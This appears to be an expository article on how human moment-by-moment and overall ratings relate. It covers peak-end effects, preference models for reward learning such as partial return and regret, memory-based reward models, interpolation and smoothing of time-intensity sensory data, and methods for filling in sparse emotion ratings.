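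An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Comparing emotional states induced by 360° videos via head-mounted display* (Voigt-Antons, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2020), found a different pattern. Live and later ratings of pleasantness did not differ overall, but the researchers averaged pleasant and unpleasant videos together, which could have hidden opposite shifts. When the 18 participants watched on an ordinary screen, they remembered the videos as less exciting (4.7) than they had rated them live (5.6). When they watched in the headset, their live and later ratings of excitement were nearly the same.

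### Does rating an experience change it?

These comparisons use live ratings as an accurate record of the experience, but rating takes attention and may change that experience. In Visalli and colleagues' study, for example, people tasted chocolate for longer when they clicked continuously.

Kahneman and colleagues worried that reporting discomfort from moment to moment might draw attention to the worst and last moments, and so create the pattern they were looking for. They repeated the cold-water experiment without live ratings, and 24 of 37 people (65%) chose the longer trial, compared with 69% in the original. Live rating was therefore not necessary for the effect, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest influence.

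Knowing what the ratings are for can also affect how people rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues showing that people often adjust their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they think it should learn. A developer who uses live feedback could measure such effects by having one group rate an agent as it acts and another group only watch, then asking both to judge the whole episode. A difference between the groups' overall judgements would show that the rating task had affected them. The virtual-reality studies could not show this, because people who rated a video live did not also judge it afterwards.

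### What addition infers from a peak-end judgement

Suppose a viewer would rate the five moments of one clip of an agent 2, 2, 8, 2 and 2 as they happen, and every moment of another five-moment clip 4. The ratings add up to 16 for the uneven clip and 20 for the steady one, so a viewer who judges by the sum would prefer the steady clip. Under the peak-end rule, the viewer would instead average the highest and last ratings, which gives 5 for the uneven clip and 4 for the steady one, and would prefer the uneven clip. If these averages are the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the viewer picks the uneven clip about 73% of the time. Using the sums as scores lowers that to less than 2%.

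An algorithm that assumes the viewer adds up the moments can explain the viewer's choices only by changing the rewards. To reach 73%, it has to make the uneven clip's total 1 higher than the steady clip's. Suppose the ordinary moments keep their rewards of 2 and 4. The uneven clip then needs a total of 21, so the algorithm has to give the peak moment a reward of 13 instead of 8. The table shows how this change affects these clips and two others.

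| Clip | Sum of live ratings | Average of peak and end | Sum of learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 22 | 5 | 32 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 16 | 8 | 21 |

A policy trained on the learned rewards would produce one impressive moment among dull ones rather than steady good behaviour, even though the viewer enjoyed the steady clip more in total. It would also receive much more reward for adding a second peak, even though a second peak doesn't change this viewer's judgement.

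The clip that ends on its peak is a harder problem because it contains the same moments as the uneven clip in a different order. Whatever rewards the algorithm gives to each kind of moment, the two clips will have the same total. The algorithm would therefore predict an even split, but the viewer would pick the clip with the peak at the end about 95% of the time. Developers can test for this by showing people the same moments in both orders, where rearranging them doesn't change their meaning. If people consistently prefer one order, addition is the wrong model of their judgement.

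The problem arises in tasks where people judge a series of actions, such as robot tasks, games and long conversations. Training usually treats a single chatbot answer as one step with one reward, so there is nothing to add up.

### Partial return and regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object to addition for a different reason. They call the sum of the rewards in a clip its partial return, because a clip usually shows only part of an episode. The standard model uses partial returns as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

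Partial return leaves out where a clip begins and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the first car has not crashed yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

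Knox and colleagues propose that people compare how much each clip's decisions gave up, which they call regret. Let V be the largest total reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)))

For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, because it wasted no steps. In another clip, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often, while the regret model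 predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

When chance affects the results, the regret of each action is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action taken. A clip of somebody buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return but some regret, because buying the ticket had a lower expected value than not buying it.

To see which model fits people better, the researchers taught participants a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, and coins brought small gains and roadblocks small losses. Participants learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van, then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had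 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They measured each model by its average penalty, the same quantity that developers minimise when they fit a reward model. The penalty was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which means that the typical probability given to people's actual choices was about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. In a separate analysis that held the difference in partial return constant, people still preferred clips in which the van's position improved more.

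Partial return would have another weakness even if people did judge by adding. If every step's reward rises by the same amount, the difference in total between two clips of equal length stays the same, so comparing such clips cannot show whether each step should earn −1 or +1. This matters a great deal for an agent that has to reach a goal, because it hurries at −1 per step but avoids the goal at +1 to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model, an algorithm can always recover rewards that lead to the right behaviour. With partial return it sometimes cannot. In practice, the regret model's advantage was clearest when data were scarce, and both models led to near-optimal driving with large sets of human preferences.

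The regret model still adds up moments, since a clip's regret is the sum of the value lost with each action. But it can explain, without assuming a memory error, why an ending might count for more than the reward at that moment, because the last frame shows what is likely to happen next. In the cold-water experiment, people had no such reason to favour a mild ending, because the same rest followed both trials. A viewer who puts extra weight on the end of a clip could therefore be making a sensible forecast, misremembering, or both.

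Showing people complete episodes could help separate forecasting from peak-end effects. If two clips start in the same place, have predictable results and run until the episode is over, nothing remains to forecast, and the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions. If people shown such clips with equal totals still preferred the one with the better ending, forecasting could not explain their preference. Knox and colleagues did not test for peak-end effects in this way.

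### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm assumes

Sensory panels teach people how to report before relying on their ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried something similar in reward learning. They kept the values in the van game the same and tried to change how people used them to compare clips.

In one experiment, researchers showed each clip with either its partial return or its regret, without telling participants to use the number. Participants' preferences moved clearly towards the preference model that matched the number shown. The method could not be used in practice, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward function. But the result shows that how people combine moments is flexible.

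Another experiment taught people to calculate either regret or partial return and gave them practice with feedback, with ten people in each group. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned, but when the researchers used the preferences to learn rewards, only training in regret helped. The rewards learned from people trained in partial return led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the weakness described above, that comparisons of totals can leave the right rewards undetermined.

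The training also transferred unevenly to a different game. People who learned the partial return rule in the van game still followed it more closely than untrained people when judging clips from a spaceship game, but people who learned the regret rule did not. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and they had less room to improve because untrained people already judged in a way that was fairly close to regret.

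The easiest method was to change the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to favour one model moved people significantly towards another.

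All the participants had learned the point values before they judged anything, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people combine moments whose value they have to feel or decide for themselves. The researchers also did not try to reduce the influence of peaks and endings. A question such as "Which clip was better in total, counting every part equally?" might do so, but there is reason to doubt it, because most of the students in the cold-water study knew which trial was longer and ignored the difference.

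### Reward models that remember

Instead of changing the people, developers can change the reward model. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each reward depend on what has happened earlier. If s is the situation at a given step, a the action, and h a memory of the episode so far, then

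total = sum over all steps of R(s, a, h)

new h = δ(old h, s, a)

Here R gives the reward and δ updates the memory after each step. The algorithm has to learn R and δ from judgements of whole episodes. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

One of their test tasks shows why a reward model can need memory. An agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the reward model receives only the agent's position, so without memory it can't tell a visit with the key from one without it. The average squared error in predicting an episode's total reward was 7.76 for a model without memory and 0.39 for the memory model that performed best overall. The researchers also gave the learned memory to the agent, which otherwise could not have known whether it had the key. Agents trained this way performed close to those given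 the true rewards and the true hidden information, and did better on two of the five tasks.

All the judgements in these experiments came from a program that knew the correct totals. The researchers made some judgements wrong by swapping labels between episodes, and the best model still performed fairly well, but random mistakes differ from a consistent human tendency. No one has yet tested whether such a model would learn the peak-end rule from real people.

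In principle it could, and the earlier clips show how. The memory only needs to hold the highest rating so far and the latest one. After each moment of the uneven clip, the average of those two is 2, 2, 8, 5 and 5. If the reward at each step is the change in this average, the rewards are 2, 0, 6, −3 and 0, which add up to 5, the viewer's judgement. For the steady clip they are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 4. One of Early and colleagues' designs also calculates each reward as the change in the predicted total from one step to the next.

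These rewards reproduce the judgements perfectly but encourage strange behaviour. The moment after the peak earns −3, although the viewer rated it 2. If the agent could stop the episode at any time, its best choice would be to stop at the peak, scoring 8 instead of 5, and the viewer would lose two mildly pleasant moments. With the discomfort series 2-5-8, a policy trained to minimise remembered discomfort would add another five minutes of discomfort at level 4, since that lowers the score from 8 to 6.

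The algorithm therefore treats the key and the peak-end rule alike. In both cases, earlier events change the value of a later moment, and a model with memory predicts people's judgements better. But the key actually determines whether the treasure is worth anything, whereas the extra five minutes only improve how the episode looks afterwards. Early and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden information is in the world or in the judge's mind, but they leave open whether an agent should follow a bias it has learned or correct for it.

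Asking people a different question might settle this, but collecting more data of the same kind would not. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would choose 30 more over a dry towel. They regarded the preference for the longer trial as a mistake, because the students simply chose the trial they remembered as less bad, rather than accepting extra pain for the sake of a better memory. Developers could give people a similar choice by asking them, at the moment when a clip could end, whether they want it to continue. They could also show people their own live ratings and let them choose again.

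Some people would probably still prefer a good ending after this. Early and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. One traveller might knowingly accept a few dull days for one spectacular evening, because the memory will last much longer than the holiday. Another might give the same rating but, on seeing the daily record, wish for a more even week. Their original ratings would not distinguish them, so the agent would also need their second answers.

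## What errors appear when a few ratings are joined into a curve?

Rating an episode while it happens avoids relying on memory, but it still leaves gaps, and every rule for filling them assumes something about what happened between the ratings. An invented sweetness curve makes the errors easy to measure, because the right answer is available at every moment:

I(t) = 10(t/5) exp(1 − t/5)

Here t is the time in seconds since the drink reached the mouth. The sweetness peaks at 10 after 5 seconds and then fades, and the area under the curve is 135.9. Suppose a panellist rates this sweetness perfectly, but only every ten seconds. The ratings are 0, 7.36, 1.99, 0.40 and 0.07, followed by values close to zero. None is near 10, because the peak came between the first two ratings.

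### What each rule assumes

The simplest rule is step-holding, which keeps each rating until the next one arrives. It assumes that nothing changes in between, so in the example the drink has no taste for ten seconds and then jumps to 7.36. A program that reads the position of a mouse also holds the last rating while the mouse is still, so a trainer in Zhang and colleagues' GUIDE experiment who stopped to think was in effect repeating that rating.

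Straight-line interpolation assumes that the sensation changes at a steady rate from one rating to the next. The resulting curve peaks at 7.36 after 10 seconds and has an area of 98.4, which is 28% too low. The lines underestimate the area by 44 units in the first ten seconds, where the true curve bulges above them, and overestimate it by about 6 later, where it sags below them. Between 5 and 10 seconds the line rises while the sweetness is falling, so if these numbers were rewards, an algorithm would be trained as if things were improving when they were getting worse.

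A cubic spline joins the ratings with a separate cubic curve for each gap and matches the slope and curvature where the pieces meet. Using one assumes that the sensation changes smoothly. The curve looks more natural than straight lines, but it still misses the peak, and the area under it depends on how its ends are treated. A spline with no curvature at either end gives an area of 107.6. Another common version, which uses one cubic for the first two gaps and another for the last two, gives 116.0 from the same ratings.

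Using one polynomial for the whole record is riskier. University of Bath's *Interpolation* gives a standard example in which polynomials through evenly spaced points swing more widely near the ends as points are added. Even a polynomial through only the seven sweetness ratings from 0 to 60 seconds gives a negative sweetness at 45 seconds.

Parametric curves make the strongest assumption. The analyst picks a formula with a few adjustable numbers and finds the values that best fit the ratings. *Sweet and powerful* (2018), a study of fruit liqueur, lists logistic curves, polynomials and differential equations among the forms researchers have tried. Fitting the formula a·t·exp(−t/b) to the ratings at 10 and 20 seconds recovers the example curve exactly, because the curve has that form. But a·t²·exp(−t/b) passes through the same two ratings and peaks at 8.1 after 7.4 seconds. At 30 seconds the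 two formulas differ by only 0.1, so a real panellist's next rating could hardly show which was right.

The table compares these results. All the curves come from the same ratings, taken every ten seconds.

| Rule | Peak | Time to peak | Area | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 10 | 5 s | 135.9 | – |
| Step-holding | 7.36 | 10 s | 98.4 | 10 |
| Straight lines | 7.36 | 10 s | 98.4 | 6.9 |
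| Cubic spline, no curvature at the ends | 7.36 | 10 s | 107.6 | 5.8 |
| Formula with t | 10 | 5 s | 135.9 | 0 |
| Formula with t² | 8.1 | 7.4 s | 111.3 | 4.8 |

A formula is most trustworthy when it describes the process that produces the sensation. ASTM notes that some researchers have fitted exponential or logistic curves to the rise and fall of time-intensity records, but that nobody has yet established which mechanism explains them. Even the simple assumption that intensity rises once and then falls once may not hold. In ASTM's example of sour salad dressings, an assessor tasted the same dressing three times and recorded two peaks the third time.

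### How wrong can a straight line be?

If a curve is smooth, the error of a straight line between two ratings is at most

h²M/8

where h is the gap between the ratings and M is the largest curvature in the gap, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes. University of Bath derives this from an exact expression for the error at any moment: half the curvature at some point in the gap, multiplied by the time since the last rating and the time until the next. The product of the two times is largest halfway across, where it equals h²/4, and half of that is h²/8.

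In the sweetness example, the curvature is greatest at the start, at 2.17 points per second squared. With ten-second gaps between ratings, the formula gives an error bound of 27 points, although the scale only goes up to 10. The largest actual error is about 6.9 points. The bound is so loose because the formula applies the starting curvature to the whole gap, while the actual curvature falls to zero by 10 seconds.

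More frequent ratings help quickly, because halving the gap divides the bound by four.

| Gap | Error allowed by the bound | Largest actual error | Area too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 27.2 | 6.9 | 28% |
| 5 s | 6.8 | 3.3 | 8% |
| 2.5 s | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2% |

Step-holding, which keeps each rating constant until the next, improves more slowly as ratings get closer together. Patera and Yano (2014), in *Interpolation*, show that its error is at most the time between ratings multiplied by the curve's steepest slope, so halving that time only halves the bound.

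In principle, researchers could use the formula to work out how often to ask for a rating. To guarantee an error of no more than 1 point in the example, they would need a rating about every 1.9 seconds. But they would have to know the curvature before measuring the curve, and people may not be able to answer that often. ASTM warns that ratings given on cue become imprecise when the intervals are short.

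It is often better to concentrate the ratings where the sensation changes fastest. In ASTM's lemonade study, the computer recorded the cursor's position every 0.1 seconds during the first second, but only every 3 seconds after the first 26. This again requires some idea of the curve's shape beforehand. The error also depends on when the ratings happen to fall. If the panellist in the example rated the sweetness at 0, 5, 15 and 25 seconds and so on, the straight lines would match the peak exactly, and the area would be only 7% too low, with almost the same number of ratings.

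### Why smoothness has to be assumed

A curve that joins two ratings will miss a burst of bitterness, however strong, that starts after the first rating and ends before the second. Only the range of the scale limits the resulting error. Patera and Yano explain more generally that interpolation works only because smoothness relates the value at one point to the values nearby.

An example from the University of Bath shows how much curvature affects the error. It approximates the square root of x with a straight line on each of two equally wide intervals. The largest error is about 0.04 from 1/4 to 1, but about 0.22 from 0 to 3/4. The square root's slope and curvature grow without limit near zero, so the bound puts no limit on the error in the second interval. A taste that arrives very suddenly would cause a similar problem.

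The error is worse when the value jumps. If it goes from 0 to 1 between two ratings, a straight line joining them passes through intermediate values that never occurred, and it is wrong by at least half a point just before or just after the jump. Shorter gaps between ratings reduce how long the error lasts, but not its maximum size.

Sweetness tends to change gradually because gum takes time to release sweetener and saliva takes time to clear it. A viewer's opinion of a game-playing agent can change at once, for example when the agent plays well for eight seconds and then falls into a pit. A straight line from a good rating before the fall to a bad one after it would give some of the good moves scores that are too low. This is an inference from the mathematics, but it suggests that developers should check whether the judgements they are joining change smoothly. They could also look for other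 information about the gap between ratings, such as a recording of the game.

### When slow ratings invent a slow change

Ratings that are too far apart can also create a pattern that never existed, an error called aliasing. Suppose someone sips a bitter drink every 12 seconds, and the bitterness swings smoothly between 10 at each sip and 0 halfway to the next. A rating every 10 seconds gives 10, 7.5, 2.5, 0, 2.5, 7.5 and 10. The joined curve shows one slow fall and recovery over a minute, but the bitterness fell and recovered five times.

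The false curve would not make an analyst suspicious, because it is smooth and all the ratings are correct. Smoothing the curve would not correct it, because the ratings contain no trace of the quick changes. Ratings can follow a regular cycle only if they come more than twice per cycle, which here means less than 6 seconds apart.

Adding a few more ratings does not necessarily make the curve more accurate. Patera and Yano use a wave that completes five cycles across an interval to show that, while the points are still too sparse, adding more does not systematically reduce the error. The wave is zero at both ends and at the midpoint, so a researcher who measured the ends and then added the midpoint to check whether the curve had settled would wrongly conclude that nothing was happening.

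An agent's behaviour can be rhythmic, as when a robot stumbles on every fourth step. A trainer who rated it at fixed intervals might see mostly stumbles or mostly good steps. Varying the intervals at random would make the curve less likely to show a slow pattern that isn't in the behaviour, but the curve between ratings would still be a guess.

### Rounding to a few categories

Gaps in the scale cause different errors from gaps in time. Suppose a panellist reports the example sweetness continuously but can only choose none, weak, moderate or strong, which the researchers score as 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. If the panellist always picks the nearest category, the record shows "strong" from 2.6 to 8.7 seconds. The height of the peak is right by chance, but its time could be anywhere in those six seconds. From 21 seconds the record shows "none", although the sweetness is still almost 1.7 at that point.

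The area is 130.6, only 4% too low, because rounding up and rounding down largely cancel out. In this case, coarse categories therefore distort the total much less than they distort the timing of the peak and the end.

Rounding also hides small differences between products. Sweetness levels of 6 and 7, for example, would both count as moderate. But if panellists' perceptions vary a little, more of them will choose "strong" for the sweeter product, so the average over many people will show the difference. When a single trainer judges a single action, there is only one rating and nothing to average, so a good move and an excellent one may receive the same number on TAMER's three-value scale.

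Even an on-screen line scale records ratings in steps. The intensities in ASTM's lemonade record are all multiples of about 0.25, so the software apparently divided the 15-point line into roughly 60 positions. These steps are much too small to matter compared with a panellist's own inconsistency.

### What smoothing removes

Real ratings contain noise from things like a slip of the hand or a moment's inattention. Interpolation preserves this noise because the curve has to pass through every rating. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. The simplest version, the moving average, weights them all equally. It assumes that the sensation changes more slowly than the errors.

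According to the University of Maryland's *Smoothing*, a moving average of m values divides independent random noise by the square root of m. It also makes peaks lower and wider. The effects below assume that the computer records the example sweetness once a second.

| Values averaged | Noise remaining | Peak | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 5 s |
| 9 | 33% | 8.8 | 6 s |
| 25 | 20% | 5.2 | 13 s |

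Smoothing moves the peak later because the curve rises faster than it falls. If the peak were symmetrical, only its height and width would change. The area stays the same only if the analyst keeps the part of the smoothed curve before the first sip. In the nine-value version, the curve is already at 3.4 at that moment. A smoothed reward would similarly credit actions taken before the event that produced it.

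Averaging lowers the peaks of brief sensations the most. If a curve of the same form also peaks at 10, but after only 2 seconds, the nine-value average lowers its peak to 5.6, compared with 8.8 for the slower curve. Two equally intense sensations would therefore receive quite different peaks. Sparse ratings leave even less room for smoothing. A three-value average of the ratings taken every ten seconds peaks at 3.3, after 20 seconds.

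Some methods preserve peaks better than others. One is the Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to each short stretch of data instead of taking a plain average. In a University of Maryland comparison, it lowered peaks the least but also removed the least noise. The University of Potsdam's *Popular Filters in Spectrometry Revisited* (2026), which deals with measurements of light, reports that the filter still makes narrow features shallower, though less than a common alternative does.

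A smoothing spline makes the compromise explicit. Li, Castura and colleagues (2012), in *A New Method for Analyzing Time Intensity Curves*, used one on records from twelve people tasting fruit liqueur. It chooses the curve μ that minimises

sum of (rating − μ)² + λ × (total squared curvature of μ)

When λ is zero, the fit penalizes only missed ratings, so the curve passes through every rating, provided there is only one at each time. As λ grows, the fit penalizes bending more heavily and the curve approaches a straight line. Li and colleagues' model also assumes one rise followed by one fall, and they say the crucial remaining problem is determining the time of the peak. *A New Method for Analyzing Time Intensity Curves* (2018), a related paper, acknowledges that real curves do not always have this shape and extends the model to several peaks.

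ASTM says analysts typically use a smoothed curve for all further calculations, whereas the University of Maryland advises using it to find peaks, then fitting a curve to the original data to measure them. The second practice seems safer for time-intensity work, where peak height is often a main result.

### More points than ratings

A spline can be sampled at any interval. Sampling it every tenth of a second turns the seven sweetness ratings from 0 to 60 seconds into 601 values, which look like a detailed recording on a graph. The spline calculates the 594 added values from the seven ratings, so they contain no new information about the drink. Treating all 601 as independent ratings would make their average seem more than nine times as precise as it is, because precision grows with the square root of the number of independent ratings.

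A smoothed curve can also look clean and still be inaccurate. In a University of Maryland example, ten noisy recordings of the same peak all look clean after smoothing, but the peaks still differ in height, width and position. Someone who saw only one curve would never notice this. Smoothing removes slow errors least effectively. When the noise was a random walk, in which each error builds on the one before, a 20-point moving average left 98% of it. A panellist who gradually becomes more generous would produce a similar drift, which would look like a real change in taste.

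Having few ratings can make a record look less noisy than it is. The University of Maryland plots two equally noisy peaks, one with ten times as many points as the other. The one with fewer points looks cleaner because it has fewer chances to show an extreme value. Plotting the actual ratings on the curve would at least show readers where the evidence is. For a reward signal, developers could log which values came from a person and which from a rule, so that nobody mistakes thousands of filled-in rewards for human judgements.

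Researchers can also avoid filling the gaps between ratings. Pedrotti and colleagues measured the aroma in gum chewers' breath once a second but had sensory ratings at only eight times. To compare the two, they averaged the breath measurements over intervals that matched the ratings. They lost some instrumental detail but did not have to invent ratings for the times in between.

### Real curves with fewer ratings

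ASTM's lemonade record can be used to check the invented example. Only one value is kept every ten seconds, and it is read off the line if the computer had no point at that time. The panellist's two drinks then give these results.

| | Sucrose, full record | Sucrose, every 10 s | Aspartame, full record | Aspartame, every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 8.85 | 8.11 | 9.10 | 8.85 |
| Time to peak | 8 s | 10 s | 11 s | 10 s |
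| Area | 100 | 93 | 264 | 270 |

The areas change much less than in the invented example, because the real sweetness rose and fell more slowly. The aspartame area is slightly too high, since the lines between ratings run above the curve during much of its long decline. But the three-second difference in time to peak disappears, and both drinks now seem to peak at 10 seconds.

Galmarini, Symoneaux and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern with chewing gum in *Could Time–Intensity by a trained panel be replaced with a progressive profile*. They compared continuous ratings by a trained panel with ratings that ordinary consumers made at intervals at home. Both groups rated sweetness, mint aroma, hardness and freshness, and could tell the gums apart. The areas under the curves were comparable for all four sensations, but the times to peak differed. The researchers concluded that consumer ratings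 could be a cheaper way to check a new gum's general profile, but should not replace continuous ratings when the changes of interest are small.

The gaps between ratings may well explain why the peak times differed, since a peak is a single moment, whereas an area draws on the whole record. But the two groups also differed in training and in where they chewed the gum, so the study cannot show which difference was responsible. Visalli and colleagues' experiment with lemon drinks was easier to interpret because its two groups of consumers were similar in make-up and differed mainly in when they answered.

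Researchers could separate the causes by keeping only the ratings in the trained panel's continuous records that fall at the times when the consumers gave theirs. Any change in the time to peak would then come from the gaps alone. Having the same panel rate at intervals in another session would show whether the task also affects the ratings, and having them do so at home would show whether the setting does. Developers could test live feedback on an agent in the same way, by deleting most of a trainer's ratings, filling the gaps with each rule in turn, and comparing the results with the deleted ratings.

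## How well have sparse ratings been turned back into continuous ones?

*Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering* (Jolly, Farrens and colleagues, 2022) tested how well missing emotion ratings can be filled in. People watched videos of performers telling personal stories and continuously rated how positive or negative they felt on a 100-point scale. A computer recorded the rating once a second. The researchers collected complete records from 203 viewers, with 28 to 46 for each of eight videos, which averaged about ten minutes. They then hid between 10% and 90% of the ratings at random, filled the gaps in several ways, and compared the results with the hidden ratings.

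Viewers of the same video often felt quite different things. The average correlation between two viewers' records was only 0.20.

### Filling the gaps from other viewers

The simplest way to estimate a hidden rating is to average other viewers' ratings at that second. Viewers agreed so little that the typical error of this estimate never fell below 25% of the scale, however many ratings the researchers kept.

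Collaborative filtering, a technique that streaming services use to recommend films, also takes account of how each person differs from the others. The version that worked best here was matrix factorisation. It starts from a table with a row for each viewer, a column for each second, and many empty cells, and estimates the rating in each cell as

rating = μ + b(viewer) + b(moment) + q(moment) · p(viewer)

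Here μ is the average of all the known ratings, b(viewer) is how far above or below that average this viewer tends to rate, and b(moment) is how far above or below it this moment tends to be rated. The last term captures differences in taste, where q and p are lists of numbers called factors, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose the overall average is 50, a viewer usually rates 5 points lower, and a joke about a funeral raises ratings by 10. Together these give an estimate of 55. If the joke scores 2 on a factor that resembles dark humour and the viewer scores 4, the algorithm multiplies the two scores and adds 8, which raises the estimate to 63. For a viewer who scores 0 on that factor, the estimate stays at 55. The algorithm receives no information about dark humour. It starts with random factors, predicts each known rating, adjusts the numbers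 to reduce the error, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. It then uses the same numbers to estimate the missing ratings.

With 10% of the ratings kept, factorisation had an error about 10 percentage points lower than the average viewer's. A simpler method, which averaged the ten most similar viewers, beat the overall average only when at least 30% of the ratings were known, probably because similarity is hard to judge from a few shared ratings. A standard statistical method that predicts each second from the others couldn't run with 10% of the ratings, but did better than factorisation once half were known.

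Neighbouring seconds evidently contain useful information, so Jolly and colleagues also tried copying each known rating to the seconds around it before factorising. Spreading each rating over 5 seconds reduced the error to between 15 and 20 points below the average viewer's. The best width depended on how many ratings were left. With 10% kept, even a 60-second spread helped. With 50% kept, spreads of 5 and 20 seconds helped but 60 seconds made no clear difference, and with 90% kept, 60 seconds made the error 2.2 points worse than no spreading. A wide spread blurs real changes, but this matters less when there would otherwise be no rating nearby.

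The lowest error with half the ratings kept was 7.1%. In their discussion, Jolly and colleagues also report an error of about 7% with only 10% of ratings kept, but this figure is not in their detailed results, so the exact error with so few ratings is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the other viewers' ratings contributed. When 10% of the seconds remain, a viewer's own ratings are only about ten seconds apart on average. The average-viewer guess ignores those ratings, factorisation uses them to estimate the viewer's general level, and spreading uses them directly. The researchers did not test drawing straight lines between each viewer's own ratings, which might have worked well if feelings changed slowly.

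Factorisation adds little when people agree. In a second test, 316 people rated emotional photographs, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.72. With 10% of the ratings kept, factorisation was only 1.5 points better than averaging the ratings.

The hidden ratings in these tests came from people who had rated continuously. Chang, Jolly and colleagues (2021) applied the method to ratings that were collected sparsely, in *Endogenous variation in ventromedial prefrontal cortex state dynamics during naturalistic viewing*. They paused a 45-minute television drama about 12 times for each of 188 viewers, at different moments for different people, and asked about 16 emotions at each pause. They then spread each rating over 60 seconds and used factorisation to estimate every viewer's emotions at every second.

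Even after spreading, one viewer's ratings covered only about a quarter of the episode, so the rest depended heavily on other viewers. The combined results fitted the plot, with hope and joy around a winning pass and sadness and fear around a serious injury. However, Chang and colleagues did not report testing the results against hidden ratings, and a group average can look plausible even when individual curves are inaccurate. Jolly and colleagues' results only weakly support filling gaps this long, because their viewers' remaining ratings were seconds apart rather than minutes.

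Another difficulty with using collaborative filtering for a reward signal is that it needs several people to have rated the same moments. Developers could show one recording of an agent to many people, but a policy in training keeps producing new episodes that nobody has rated. To estimate ratings for those episodes, a program needs information about what happens in them.

### Asking only where the feeling turns

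*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the contents of a recording to choose which moments people should rate. Players watch a recording of their own game and mark how their arousal, meaning how excited or tense they felt, rose and fell. PREFAB predicts when arousal changed direction, has the player rate only those parts, and fills in the rest.

The predictions come from a neural network that receives three seconds of screen images and game data at a time, along with facts about the player such as age and favourite type of game. The researchers trained it on the records of more than 120 people who had played nine games and rated the full recordings. The network gives each moment a score, and training adjusts the scores to predict whether arousal rose, fell or stayed the same from one second to the next. The rule is a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with room for ties. If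 d is the later score minus the earlier one,

P(rose) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − d))

P(fell) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + d))

and the remaining probability is for no change. Two equal scores give a 27% chance of a rise, a 27% chance of a fall, and a 46% chance of no change.

The scores for a whole recording form a curve. The program finds the curve's peaks and troughs, cuts a five-second clip around each, and merges clips that overlap.

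Moon and colleagues tested the choice of clips by comparing the chosen clips with those that the same procedure would cut from players' full ratings. The table gives the results for TopDown, a two-minute shooting game. The overlap score is 1 when the clips match perfectly. The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of the recording that the method skipped and the share it should have skipped.

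| How the clips were chosen | Overlap score | Error in share skipped |
|---|---|---|
| PREFAB | 0.66 | 12 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.60 | 30 |
| Same network, predicting the level of arousal | 0.58 | 17 |
| Random | 0.51 | 15 |
| Changes in the game score | 0.33 | 31 |

PREFAB had the best overlap in all nine games, but its overlap was always below 0.7. The overlap score for evenly spaced clips overstates how useful they were, because they covered almost the whole recording and so saved the player very little work. Predicting the direction of change worked better than predicting the level, apparently because the level predictions fluctuated with small changes on the screen and created false turning points.

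The researchers then asked 25 people, 21 of them men, to play TopDown three times and rate one recording in full, one in clips, and one in clips that they watched once before rating. Afterwards, the players saw all three curves alongside the recordings without knowing which method had produced each curve. The first four rows below are averages on a five-point scale.

| | Full recording | Clips | Clips with preview |
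|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 2.60 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Physical effort | 2.08 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Confidence while rating | 3.52 | 3.36 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy of the finished curve | 3.96 | 3.08 | 3.76 |
| Segments they wanted to correct | 2.88 | 4.52 | 3.72 |
| Chose it as the best method | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Chose it as the worst method | 10 | 12 | 3 |

Clips with previews took significantly less effort than the full recording and gave players more confidence. Clips without previews had neither advantage, and players judged the resulting curves significantly less accurate. Several said they had to react to very short clips before they understood what was happening.

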